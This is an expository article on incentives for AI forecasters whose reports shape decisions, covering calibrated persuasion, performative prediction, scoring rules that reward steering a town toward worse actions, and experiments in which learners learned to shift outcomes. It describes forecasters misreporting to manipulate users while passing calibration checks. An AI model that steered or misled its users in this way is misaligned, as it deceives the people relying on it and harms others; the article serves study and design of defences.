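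Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw the AI's probability and could then change their guess. The researchers chose which cards to show so that players' own impressions matched the AI's probabilities more closely in some groups than in others. When a player's first guess was poor, the final guess was the best available at least 15 percentage points more often in the more closely matched groups. Recalibrating the AI for the worst-matched group gained only about 2 points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that users can learn more efficiently how best to combine their own confidence with the AI's when the two are perfectly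 aligned.

### Mistake or preference

The case for exaggeration also requires the town's hesitation to be a mistake. Perhaps the town waits for 0.4 because an evacuation really costs it 40, including lost business and frightened residents, and the developer's table counts only 20. The town would behave the same way if it were mistaken, but now a report of 0.40 when the true probability is 0.30 would lead it to pay 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30. The exaggeration would lose the town 10 instead of saving it 10.

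An observer can't tell the two towns apart from behaviour alone, and the research literature is a poor guide to how often people are simply wrong. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI predictions. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. In the other 29, participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored.

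### Advisers with an interest in the decision

If the trainer and the user want different things, exaggeration can no longer be justified as good for the user. Economists have studied this problem with human advisers, and their standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). In one version, the town moves some share of its residents, and its ideal share equals the flood probability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adviser's ideal share is always 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the actual share and its ideal.

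If the town believed every number, the adviser would add 0.1 to each one. A town that expects this subtracts 0.1, so the adviser adds more, and only vague messages remain credible. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the town responds by moving 15% or 65% of residents, respectively. An adviser who believes exactly 0.3 would like to move 40%, which is equally far from both, so no adviser gains by sending the wrong message. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the town learns nothing.

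In this model, the adviser's interest reduces the information the town receives without misleading the town, which knows the bias and allows for it. A town that takes a trained forecaster's output at face value can be misled.

Payment is one way to restore precise reports. Boutilier's compensation rule pays the expert a proper score minus her private gain. The forecaster who gained 1 from every evacuation reported 0.2 whenever she believed the probability was between 0.10 and 0.2. Charging her 1 per evacuation cancels that gain, so she does best by reporting honestly. If the town underestimates her interest and charges only 0.75, she still gains 0.25 from each evacuation, but she benefits from exaggerating only when her belief is between 0.15 and 0.2. The town's worst loss falls from 10 to 5.

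Boutilier also shows that the town can tighten this limit without raising the penalty everywhere. The score has to be steep only near the probabilities at which the decision changes, because a small lie elsewhere doesn't affect it. The forecaster doesn't need to know the town's decision rule in advance, as long as she can check afterwards what the town decided.

A developer who wrote an interest in evacuations into a model's loss could remove it. Compensation therefore matters for trained models mainly when the interest enters by a route the developer doesn't control, such as customer ratings. The size of the interest is then hard to know, and the guarantee depends on how accurately it is estimated.

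### Persuasion that passes a calibration test

Users more often check whether a forecaster's past forecasts were calibrated and, if so, trust its numbers. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, ask how far an expert with an interest in the decision can misreport and still pass such a test. In their example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8, so the honest forecast of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, an expert who forecasts 100% and 0% instead fails the test. An expert who moves the honest forecasts toward 50%, to 60% and 40%, passes.

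Their general result is that, over the long run, an expert can pass a calibration test while merging honest forecasts, as long as each merged forecast equals the average of those it replaces. Suppose half of all days have a flood probability of 0.10 and half have 0.30, and the expert gains from evacuations, so she reports 0.20 every day. Floods follow 20% of these reports, which makes her perfectly calibrated. At 0.20, evacuating and staying have the same expected cost, and if the town breaks the tie by leaving, it evacuates every day at a cost of 20. With honest forecasts, it would have stayed on the low-risk days and paid 15 a day on average.

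Jain and Perchet prove that a user who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as one who always takes the best fixed action. This guarantee is weak for the town, since always staying and always leaving both give a loss of 20 here. The expert's reports have left the town no better off than it would be without a forecaster.

Decision calibration is a stricter requirement. For each action, forecasts must be right on average over the days when they lead to that action. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the decision-calibrated predictor that is best for the sender. The constant forecast of 0.20 is also decision-calibrated.

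Real tests also tolerate some error, which leaves room for exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.15 every day, an expert can report 0.20 on 40% of days and 0.15 on the rest with an average calibration error of only 0.02. The town then evacuates on that 40% of days, when it should have stayed. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out the best use of such a tolerance when the designer's gain depends only on the forecast. The resulting forecasts are too high where the true probability is high, too low where it is low, and exact in the middle. Feng and Tang note that ordinary neural networks often show this pattern of errors and offer their theory as an explanation. The pattern is weak evidence of any hidden interest, since a training loss that rewards confident outputs is enough to produce it.

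The merging does raise squared error, from an average of 0.15 for the honest forecasts to 0.16 for the constant 0.20. But the town can see the difference only if it has a better forecaster to compare with, or if it splits the days by something it can observe. If the low-risk days are the ones with low water in the morning, the town will find in its records that floods are three times as common after high water, even though the forecast is always 0.20.

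### Who else reads the number

The exaggerated report benefits the confused town by the town's own standard, since it would rather pay 20 than 30. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their adjustment as a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. A defender could add that a number does a forecast's job if it reliably leads people to the right action.

The exaggeration can harm other users of the forecast. The school with a threshold of 0.35 would stay open on an honest forecast of 0.30, at an expected cost of 30. On a forecast of 0.40 it closes, at a cost of 35. The exaggeration saves the town 10 and costs the school 5, so with three such schools the neighbourhood as a whole is worse off. It also misleads anyone who uses the record to learn what the forecaster expected. In Murphy's terms, the forecast has gained value for the town but lost consistency and quality.

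Whether the calibrated probability can be recovered depends on where the exaggeration happens. Vodrahalli and colleagues left the original adviser unchanged and applied a two-parameter formula to its output, so anyone who knew the formula could recover the calibrated probability. A forecaster trained on the town's costs may contain no calibrated probability to recover. A developer who keeps the probability separate from the recommendation can publish both the 0.30 and the advice to evacuate. The school can then use the probability and ignore the recommendation, as can the town if it has good reasons to wait.

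## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Until now the town could evacuate but could not affect whether the river flooded. Suppose it now has a sluice gate upstream that diverts water onto empty marshland. On one kind of stormy morning, the river floods 80% of the time if the gate stays shut and 25% of the time if the town opens it. Opening the gate is free, and the town does so whenever the forecast flood probability is above 0.5. We ignore evacuation here.

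Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a town opens its flood gate only if the forecast probability of a flood is above 0.5. The river floods 25% of the time when the gate is open and 80% of the time when it is shut. Any forecast above 0.5 therefore makes the probability of a flood 0.25, and any other forecast makes it 0.80, so no forecast matches the probability that results from it. Boeken (2026) uses these numbers in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* to show that a single honest forecast may not exist.

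### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Let $f(q)$ be the probability of a flood after the town has heard the forecast $q$. An honest forecast is one that is still true once people have reacted to it, so it has to satisfy

$$f(q) = q.$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The town's $f$ has none, so every forecast is self-defeating.

Squared error still ranks the reports, but the ranking doesn't help the town. The forecaster gets the lowest expected squared error, 0.25, by reporting exactly 0.5. The town then leaves the gate shut and floods 80% of the time. A report of 0.51 would lead the town to open the gate and cut the risk to 25%, but its expected squared error is slightly higher, at 0.255. Retraining on recent records makes the reports alternate between 0.80 and 0.25. A forecaster trained on shut-gate days learns to report 0.80, so the town opens the gate. Retrained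 on the open-gate days that follow, it learns to report 0.25, and the town shuts the gate again.

A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. Readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

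$$f(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

This has three fixed points, at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, and the newspaper could honestly publish any of them. The table gives the expected squared error of each, and of two reports that are not fixed points.

| Report | Chance of a run after the report | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
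| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The honest reports of 0.10 and 0.90 score the same, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second nearly always ruins it. Announcing that a run is certain scores best, but it makes a run 94.6% likely and so overstates the probability by about five points.

This can happen even if there is only one fixed point. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% plus half the forecast. The only honest report is 0.20, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. But the expected squared error of any report $q$ is $0.1 + 0.3q$, so a report of 0 has the lowest error. A run then follows 10% of the time instead of 20%, so in this case the dishonest report happens to be good for the bank.

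Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper score, there are cases like this one in which the only fixed point is not the best-scoring report. Under mild assumptions about how $f$ varies, the two coincide only by a fluke. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, their limit on the dishonesty of the best-scoring report is

$$|q - f(q)| \;\le\; L\,\big|q - \tfrac12\big|,$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$, or how strongly the forecast can move the outcome. A forecast that nobody reacts to has $L = 0$ and should be honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common.

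They also offer a fix for yes-or-no events. If the designer knows an upper limit on $L$, the designer can choose a scoring rule whose best reports are as close to honest as desired. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this.

Oesterheld and colleagues find that some kinds of training avoid the distortion. If a developer repeatedly retrains on the latest records and treats them as given, the forecast tends towards a fixed point when there is one. In the bank with one fixed point, a forecast of 0.50 produces runs 35% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.35, the one after is 0.275, and later forecasts approach 0.20. In the bank with three, a forecaster that starts above 0.60 ends up at 0.90 and one that starts below it ends up at 0.10. Either final forecast matches the resulting chance of a run, but the starting point determines whether that chance is high or low.

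### One forecast for each action

The river forecaster can escape its dilemma by giving two flood probabilities, 0.80 if the gate stays shut and 0.25 if it opens. These are conditional forecasts, and they can both be true whatever the town does. The temperature projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, are also conditional, with a separate projection for each path that emissions might take.

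It works because the forecast affects the river only through the gate, so once the gate's position is fixed, the forecast makes no further difference. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. They prove that if we know only the causal diagram, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

Whether they do depends on the town. Suppose farmers also read the forecast and, when it is alarming, pump water off their fields into the river. The river level then depends on the forecast even when the gate's position is known, so the forecaster would have to condition on the pumping as well. In a smaller example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a professor asks for predictions about nearby restaurants but doesn't say what they would order at each. A forecaster could then cause the professor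 to order something cheap at one restaurant by predicting a disappointing meal there.

The records can also be misleading. If the town opened the gate mainly in the worst storms, floods may have been more common with the gate open than shut, and a forecaster without data on the storms would wrongly attribute the floods to the gate. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by assuming that nothing outside the model influences both the action and the outcome. They extend their results to cases where the forecaster has data on the shared causes, such as the rainfall.

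### Talking the town out of the better action

Conditional forecasts make honesty possible, but an accuracy score may still reward dishonest forecasts. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), two actions have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the user takes whichever has the higher forecast.

For the town, success means staying dry. Suppose that on another kind of morning, the town stays dry half the time if it opens the gate and a quarter of the time if it leaves the gate shut.

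| Forecast of staying dry | Town's action | True chance of staying dry | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 if open, 0.25 if shut (honest) | opens the gate | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 if open, 0.25 if shut | leaves it shut | 0.25 | about −0.19 |

The score is negative squared error, so higher is better. The forecaster improves its score by understating what the gate can do, which persuades the town not to take the better action and halves the town's chance of staying dry. The understatement also lowers the expected penalty under the log score, from 0.69 to 0.56.

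A check of the forecaster's record would find nothing wrong, because its false forecast was for an open gate and the gate stayed shut. The forecast for a shut gate was 0.25, and the town stayed dry on a quarter of the days the gate was shut.

The cause is the $p(1-p)$ term in the expected squared error, where $p$ is the true probability. A report can change this term only if it affects $p$. The term is highest when $p$ is one half and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain, so a forecaster whose report can determine the action gains by steering the town towards the action with the more predictable result.

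Squared error treats a sure flood the same as a sure escape. Accuracy and the town's interest would still agree if opening the gate kept the town dry 98% of the time. But if the town would stay dry 60% of the time with the gate open and 2% with it shut, an honest forecast that leads to opening the gate has an expected squared error of 0.24, while a false one that keeps it shut has an error of only 0.02. Hudson describes the extreme case, in which a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one.

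Scoring a forecaster only on accuracy can therefore reward it for steering outcomes, even though the developer never specified a preferred outcome. Knowing which report gets the best score does not establish whether a trained model would find and exploit such reports.

Rewarding improvement instead of accuracy doesn't remove the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses a market to choose between solar and wind energy. Each expert earns the difference between their score and that of the previous forecast. The last forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The next expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns 0 because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If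 the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9.

The expert steers the company towards the option whose previous forecast was most mistaken, which leaves the company with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5. The expert isn't penalized for lying about wind because, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains, the market for a decision that nobody carries out is void.

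Othman and Sandholm prove that, when the user takes the action with the highest forecast, no symmetric scoring rule gives a single expert the right incentives. A symmetric rule would give the same scores if flood and dry swapped places. They also construct a rule that works, which must treat success and failure differently.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that covers users with any decision rule. A score fails for some users if certain outcomes are easier to forecast than others, which is true of the Brier and log scores. The failure can then affect even the forecast for the action the user takes, which anyone could check. Suppose the town opens its gate unless the forecast chance of staying dry is at most 0.4 with the gate open and at least 0.4 with it shut. Honest forecasts of 0.50 with the gate open and 0.25 with it shut lead the town to open it, and they score −0.25. Forecasts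 of 0.40 for both keep it shut and score higher, at −0.21, although the true chance of staying dry is then 0.25.

### Paying the forecaster what the town gains

The earlier proof that an exact decision loss never penalizes honesty relied on the assumption that the town's action doesn't change the river. Conditional forecasts, one for each action, make that assumption unnecessary. If both forecasts are honest, the town picks its best action, and no other report can lead it to a better one. If a dry day scores 1 and a flood scores 0, the honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.5, and the one whose reports keep the gate shut has an expected score of 0.25.

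This score rewards the forecaster for outcomes the town wants. Decision-aware training, which seemed the more dangerous kind, therefore removes an incentive for steering that accuracy-only training would create.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies payment schemes for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, when the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. It shows that every scheme that makes honesty optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project, with each share paying 1 per unit of utility. An expert who holds shares wants the project to succeed, and so recommends the best action. If the price rises with each share, the number the expert buys reveals what they expect a share to be worth.

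In the town, a simple version pays

$$q\,y - \tfrac12 q^2,$$

where $q$ is the forecast chance of staying dry under the recommended action and $y$ is 1 if the town does stay dry. The expert in effect buys $q$ shares for a total of $q^2/2$. If the expert recommends opening the gate, the best purchase is 0.5 shares, for an expected profit of 0.125. If the expert recommends leaving it shut, the best purchase is 0.25 shares, for a profit of about 0.03. The expert does best by recommending the open gate and reporting 0.5.

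This payment is closer to an accuracy score than it looks. It equals half of $y - (q-y)^2$, which is a bonus of 1 for each dry day minus the squared error. Moving the town from the open gate to the shut one lowers the expected squared error by 0.0625 but also lowers the expected bonus by 0.25, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the town.

A forecast of expected utility also gives the probability when there are only two outcomes, but not when there are more. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme of this kind can give the expert a strict reason to be honest only about the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose opening the gate gives an even chance of no damage or damage of 100. The expert could instead claim an 80% chance of damage of 50 and a 10% chance of each extreme, and be paid the same because the average is still 50. The scheme therefore doesn't guarantee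 the town an honest answer about the chance of the worst case.

Boeken and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that the designer knows something more, namely that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount $\Delta$. They then add a small accuracy term to the utility score:

$$S = U(a_F, y) + \Delta \cdot S'(F_{a_F}, y).$$

Here $a_F$ is the action that the forecast leads the user to take, $F_{a_F}$ is the forecast for that action, and $S'$ is a strictly proper score. Both $U$ and $S'$ run from 0 to 1. The forecaster can gain at most $\Delta$ in accuracy by steering the user away from the best action, but it always loses more than $\Delta$ in utility by doing so. It therefore leads the user to the best action, and the accuracy term then makes the honest forecast for that action the only optimal one.

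The town's actions differ by 0.25 in expected utility, so the designer can take $\Delta$ to be 0.2. With $S'$ as 1 minus squared error, an honest forecaster earns 0.65 on average. If the forecaster overstates the chance of staying dry with the gate open as 0.90, the town still opens the gate, but the forecaster earns 0.618. If it understates that chance so that the town keeps the gate shut, it earns at most 0.4125.

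The size of the gap is hard to know in advance, and on some mornings the two actions may be almost equally good. But misjudging it can do only limited harm. An honest forecast of a yes-or-no event always has an expected $S'$ of at least 0.75, so steering can gain at most 0.25 in accuracy, multiplied by the weight. With a weight of 0.2, the forecaster would never steer the town into an action that was worse by 0.05 or more. If a flood costs 100, the expected loss from steering is less than 5. A designer who doesn't know the gap can therefore choose the weight based on how much loss from steering the town could accept.

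### Untaken actions and wrong utilities

The accuracy term scores only the forecast for the action the town takes. When the gate is open, a forecast of 0.05 for a shut gate earns as much as the true 0.25, because both lead to the same action and nobody sees what would have happened with the gate shut. Boeken and colleagues show that when the user always takes the action with the highest forecast utility, forecasts for the other actions can affect any score only by changing which action the user takes.

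This may not matter to the town, which only wants to make the right choice, but it matters to anyone else who uses the number. For example, an engineer deciding whether to pay for a second gate wants to know how much the first one helps. If the forecast for a shut gate is 0.05, the gate appears to raise the chance of staying dry by 45 points instead of 25.

An error in the utility is worse, because training then rewards the forecaster for steering the town towards the wrong action. Suppose the diverted water ruins a farm's crop at a cost of 60, which the town counts but the developer's table leaves out. By the town's count, opening the gate costs 110 on average (50 for floods and 60 for the crop) and leaving it shut costs 75, so with honest forecasts the town leaves it shut.

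In the developer's table, opening the gate costs only 50. The forecaster can therefore increase its reward by reporting an 80% chance that the town stays dry with the gate open and a 10% chance with it shut. From this report, the town calculates a cost of 80 for opening the gate and 90 for keeping it shut, so it opens the gate and ends up 35 worse off than if it had kept the gate shut. An error in the cost table also led to dishonest reports when the town could only evacuate, but here those reports lead the town to send water onto someone's land.

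Hudson raises further doubts about rewarding a forecaster with the user's utility. In general settings, it is hard to specify what the user wants. An outcome might also change what the user wants or whether the user can report honestly, and a forecaster rewarded according to the user's report would gain from such outcomes. A symmetric accuracy score avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to specify which outcomes are good.

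### Trying every action

A designer can keep an accuracy score and still get honest forecasts for every action if the user chooses among all the actions at random and adjusts the score. Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires the user to take each one with some probability above zero.

Random choice alone doesn't ensure that honest forecasts score best. Suppose the town that left the gate shut when both forecasts were 0.40 now sets the gate by a coin toss on one day in three. Boeken and colleagues calculate that the honest forecasts score about −0.24 and the false ones about −0.22, so the false ones still score better.

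The adjustment divides each day's score by the probability of the action the town took. This gives rare actions exactly enough extra weight to offset their rarity, so the average score over many days becomes the sum of the scores for the two gate positions, however often the town chose each. The honest forecasts have a squared error of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, which is better than the 0.26 + 0.21 = 0.47 for the forecasts of 0.40. The forecaster can still influence the gate but can't improve its average score by doing so.

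Keeping the forecasts honest in this way makes the town's decisions worse. If the town keeps the gate shut against its own judgement one day in ten, it loses 25 on each of those days, or 2.5 a day on average. It could reduce this to one day in a thousand, but then it would test the shut-gate forecast only about once every three years, and each test would get a thousand times the weight. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, that they may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Some actions are also too dangerous to try even once.

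Trying every action helps with ordinary training too. Boeken and colleagues show that if the gate takes each position some of the time, and the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each, one round of retraining with a strictly proper score gives the correct forecasts, and the next round leaves them unchanged. In the town from the start of this section, retraining would give 0.80 for a shut gate and 0.25 for an open one, and the forecasts would stop alternating. The result applies to fitting existing records. If the developer instead picked among finished forecasters by their live Brier scores, they would choose the one whose forecasts led the town to keep the gate shut.

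A user who doesn't need the forecasts can ask for a recommendation instead. Chen and colleagues show that this works without random choice for a broad class of preferences, including those of a user who maximizes expected value. The scheme again depends on knowing the user's preferences, and the user learns which action to take but not why.

### Subtracting the part nobody could predict

The steering came from the term $p(1-p)$, so another approach is to remove it from the score. That leaves only $(q-p)^2$, the divergence between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecaster scores zero whichever action the town takes, so it gains nothing by steering the town toward an action with a more predictable outcome.

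Nobody knows $p$, but the user can estimate it from several outcomes under the same forecast and action. If the town stayed dry on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ such days, Boeken and colleagues estimate the divergence as

$$(\hat p - q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The second part corrects for luck in a small sample. If the forecast was 0.25 and the town stayed dry on three of ten days, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0233, or about −0.02. A true divergence can't be negative, but over many such samples the estimates average to the correct value. Boeken and colleagues prove that this is enough to make honest forecasts optimal for a forecaster that optimizes its average score, even with only two days per group.

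With this score, the town's forecaster no longer gains by reporting 0.40 for both gate positions, because it now gets a penalty of $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. But the forecaster that understated the gate's effect still gets zero, the same as an honest one, because its forecast for the shut gate was exactly right. So the score removes the reward for steering without penalizing it. The town has to try both positions to give the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about both.

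For each action the town takes, the estimate also needs at least two days with the same forecast and the same underlying probabilities. Weather forecasters have many similar days, but a government deciding once whether to dam a river has only one outcome.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes giving the same question to two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the other's. If the town chooses an action with a more predictable outcome, both scores rise by the same amount and the difference stays the same, so neither forecaster has a reason to prefer an action for its predictability.

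The town also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. Under Hudson's "optimistic" rule, it believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters say the town has a 20% chance of staying dry with the gate open and a 25% chance with it shut. The town keeps the gate shut and both forecasters earn zero. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 50% for the open gate, the town opens it. That forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.09 lower than its rival's, and it earns the difference as profit.

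Exaggeration fails for the same reason. If one forecaster claims that the town stays dry 90% of the time with the gate shut, the town leaves it shut, and a rival that reports 0.25 gains 0.4225. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the town takes its best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The forecasters are scored only on accuracy, so nobody has to write down the town's utility for them.

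Forecasts for untaken actions are again only weakly honest, but the town can improve them with less risk than before. With some extra conditions on how it randomizes, the town can restrict its random choices to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, so it never has to try a disastrous one. Having many possible actions isn't a great obstacle either, because the town can repeatedly split them into halves and ask which half contains the best one. A thousand gate settings would take about ten comparisons.

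Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight background variables. A simulated user mostly chose the actions with the highest forecast utility. The training gradient ran through the user's choice, so the forecaster was directly rewarded for influencing it. Under an ordinary log score, the forecaster became more accurate on the actions the user took, but its accuracy over all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The user's utility stopped improving at about that point. With zero-sum training, both measures of accuracy and the user's utility kept rising.

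In a second test, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Zero-sum training between two varied predictions from the same model worked faster than cutting off the gradient through the user's choice, and it left the user better off. These results show that the method works when the incentive to steer is as strong as a designer can make it, but the simulation is tiny and uses no real-world data.

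The theory assumes that both forecasters know the same things, and it can fail if they don't. Suppose the town averages the two forecasts, which Hudson also proves safe when knowledge is shared. Both forecasters know that the town stays dry 50% of the time with the gate open. One knows that the true figure for a shut gate is 25%, and the other believes it is 55%. If both report honestly, the averages are 50% for open and 40% for shut, so the town opens the gate and both earn zero. If the better-informed forecaster instead reports 25% for the open gate, that average drops to 37.5% and the town leaves the gate shut. The forecaster then earns 0.09 from its rival's mistake about the shut gate, and its own false report isn't scored because the gate was never opened.

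## Selected for an outcome versus pursuing it

A scoring rule can reward a forecaster for steering a town towards the wrong action, but a forecaster trained with that rule may never learn to do this. Or it may learn to steer the town even though nothing inside it aims at an outcome.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does not search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, the lookup table trained on the town's costs is not an optimizer. A program stored 0.95 in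 it because that number led to a low cost, and the table only returns the number stored in a row.

The worry about decision-aware training is that it could produce a forecaster that does its own searching. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. Training selects the forecaster's parameters by the outcomes of the decisions people make from its reports.
2. The forecaster can represent how its reports affect those outcomes.
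3. A forecaster that uses this knowledge to choose its reports scores better in training than one that doesn't.
4. The habit of choosing reports this way persists in situations that training didn't cover.

If all four are true, the deployed forecaster will report whatever number it predicts will lead to the outcome it is pursuing, even if that number differs from its actual estimate.

### Selecting by outcomes

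Decision-aware training selects parameters by a decision loss, but when it uses old records, it can't favour reports that change the river. This objection to the first premise applies to most decision-focused learning in practice.

Live data don't automatically change this. Take the bank whose chance of a run is 10% plus half the forecast, where 0.20 is the only honest report and 0 has the lowest squared error. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.10, the developer sees whether a run follows, and the program adjusts the report to reduce the error on that outcome. Runs follow 15% of the time, so the average adjustment moves the report up, although a lower report would have led to fewer runs and a smaller error. The program calculates how the error would change if the report moved and the outcome stayed the same. In symbols, with $f(q)$ as the chance of a run after a report of $q$, the slope it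 follows is

$$2\,\big(q - f(q)\big) = q - 0.2,$$

which is zero at the honest report. The slope of the error the forecaster would actually get is 0.3 everywhere, which would push every report down to 0.

Programmers can produce this effect deliberately with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a number unchanged but makes the gradient calculation treat it as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson analyse forecasters trained this way and show that the protection depends on the update method. Several common methods, such as policy gradients, lack it. A policy gradient method has the forecaster try varied reports and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the bank example, the average squared error is 0.13 for a report of 0.10 and 0.19 for a report of 0.30, so the method shifts the forecaster towards lower reports. Because it compares only the final scores, it takes account of everything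 the report caused.

| Training method | Report it favours in the bank |
|---|---|
| Gradient step on each observed outcome | 0.20 |
| Repeated retraining on the latest records | 0.20 |
| Policy gradient on the live score | 0 |
| Estimating the average live score of each report and choosing the best | 0 |
| Searching for training settings with the lowest total live error | 0 |

Every method in the table uses squared error rather than a decision loss. A developer who knew only that a forecaster was trained solely for accuracy couldn't tell which report it would settle on.

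Some alignment researchers call the first two cases partial agency, meaning that training optimizes the forecaster's report to match the outcome but does not optimize the report's effect on the outcome. We want this from a forecaster, because it should adjust its beliefs to fit the world without changing the world to match them.

The same limit usually applies from one day to the next. Suppose a slightly wrong report on Monday would make Tuesday's river easier to predict. The wrong report raises Monday's error, so Monday's update weakens the parts of the model that produced it. Tuesday's update strengthens the parts that predicted Tuesday well, which need not be the same ones. The parts that misreport bear the whole penalty but share the benefit with the rest of the model, so they tend to lose influence over time. A reinforcement learning algorithm that credited Monday's report with Tuesday's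 result would remove this disadvantage.

### A forecaster that learned to steer

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changes to a training method can bring back such an effect. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn it at more than chance rates even with unlimited capacity and training.

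The forecaster in their first test predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0. Its loss is squared error, so the honest prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 gives a total expected error of 2. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes all the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

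Forecasters trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of the forecaster in parallel. Every few steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the new copies' learning rates. With large populations, the forecasters often learned to predict more than 0.5. The loss was still squared error, but selection favoured copies whose past predictions had made the present easy to predict.

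Each of these forecasters consisted of two adjustable numbers, with no model of the world and no way to search for a plan, so it met none of the conditions for pursuing an outcome. Selection alone was enough to make them steer. This makes the test more worrying than the four-premise argument in one respect, because a forecaster can distort its reports in ways that change the world even if it has no model of its effects. The test is less worrying in another respect, because such a forecaster can't invent a new way to steer when its circumstances change.

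The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step, so always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its reward on the current step, so it should have defected. Population-based training often led it to cooperate, and so did an outer training loop that maximized total reward over several steps.

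One learner cooperated without any outer loop. It kept a running estimate of the reward for each action, took the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time, and otherwise chose at random. Because it usually repeated its previous action, most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. The two estimates became nearly equal, and in three of five runs the learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. It did not look ahead, but its estimates counted the correlation between its present and past actions as a benefit of the present action, which had the same effect as planning.

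Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that makes the future easier benefits a competitor instead of itself. This made the learners' behaviour nearly normal again in both tests, although a population of 10 with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In Krueger and colleagues' third experiment, a simulated news service, a small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click and showed that article first. By design, seeing an article raised the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 learners made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it changed users' interests more and moved the mix of users away from its starting point faster.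 Compared with ordinary learners at the same accuracy, these learners changed the audience more once accuracy passed 60%, but less below that. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive to change the audience.

The rules of that simulation guaranteed some shift, so the experiment gives evidence about how a training method can increase the shift, not about how large it is on a real news site. A weather service that runs several models and keeps whichever has the lowest error in use applies the same kind of selection as population-based training, however carefully it trained each one. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid choosing between saved versions of their predictor by the errors they made after deployment.

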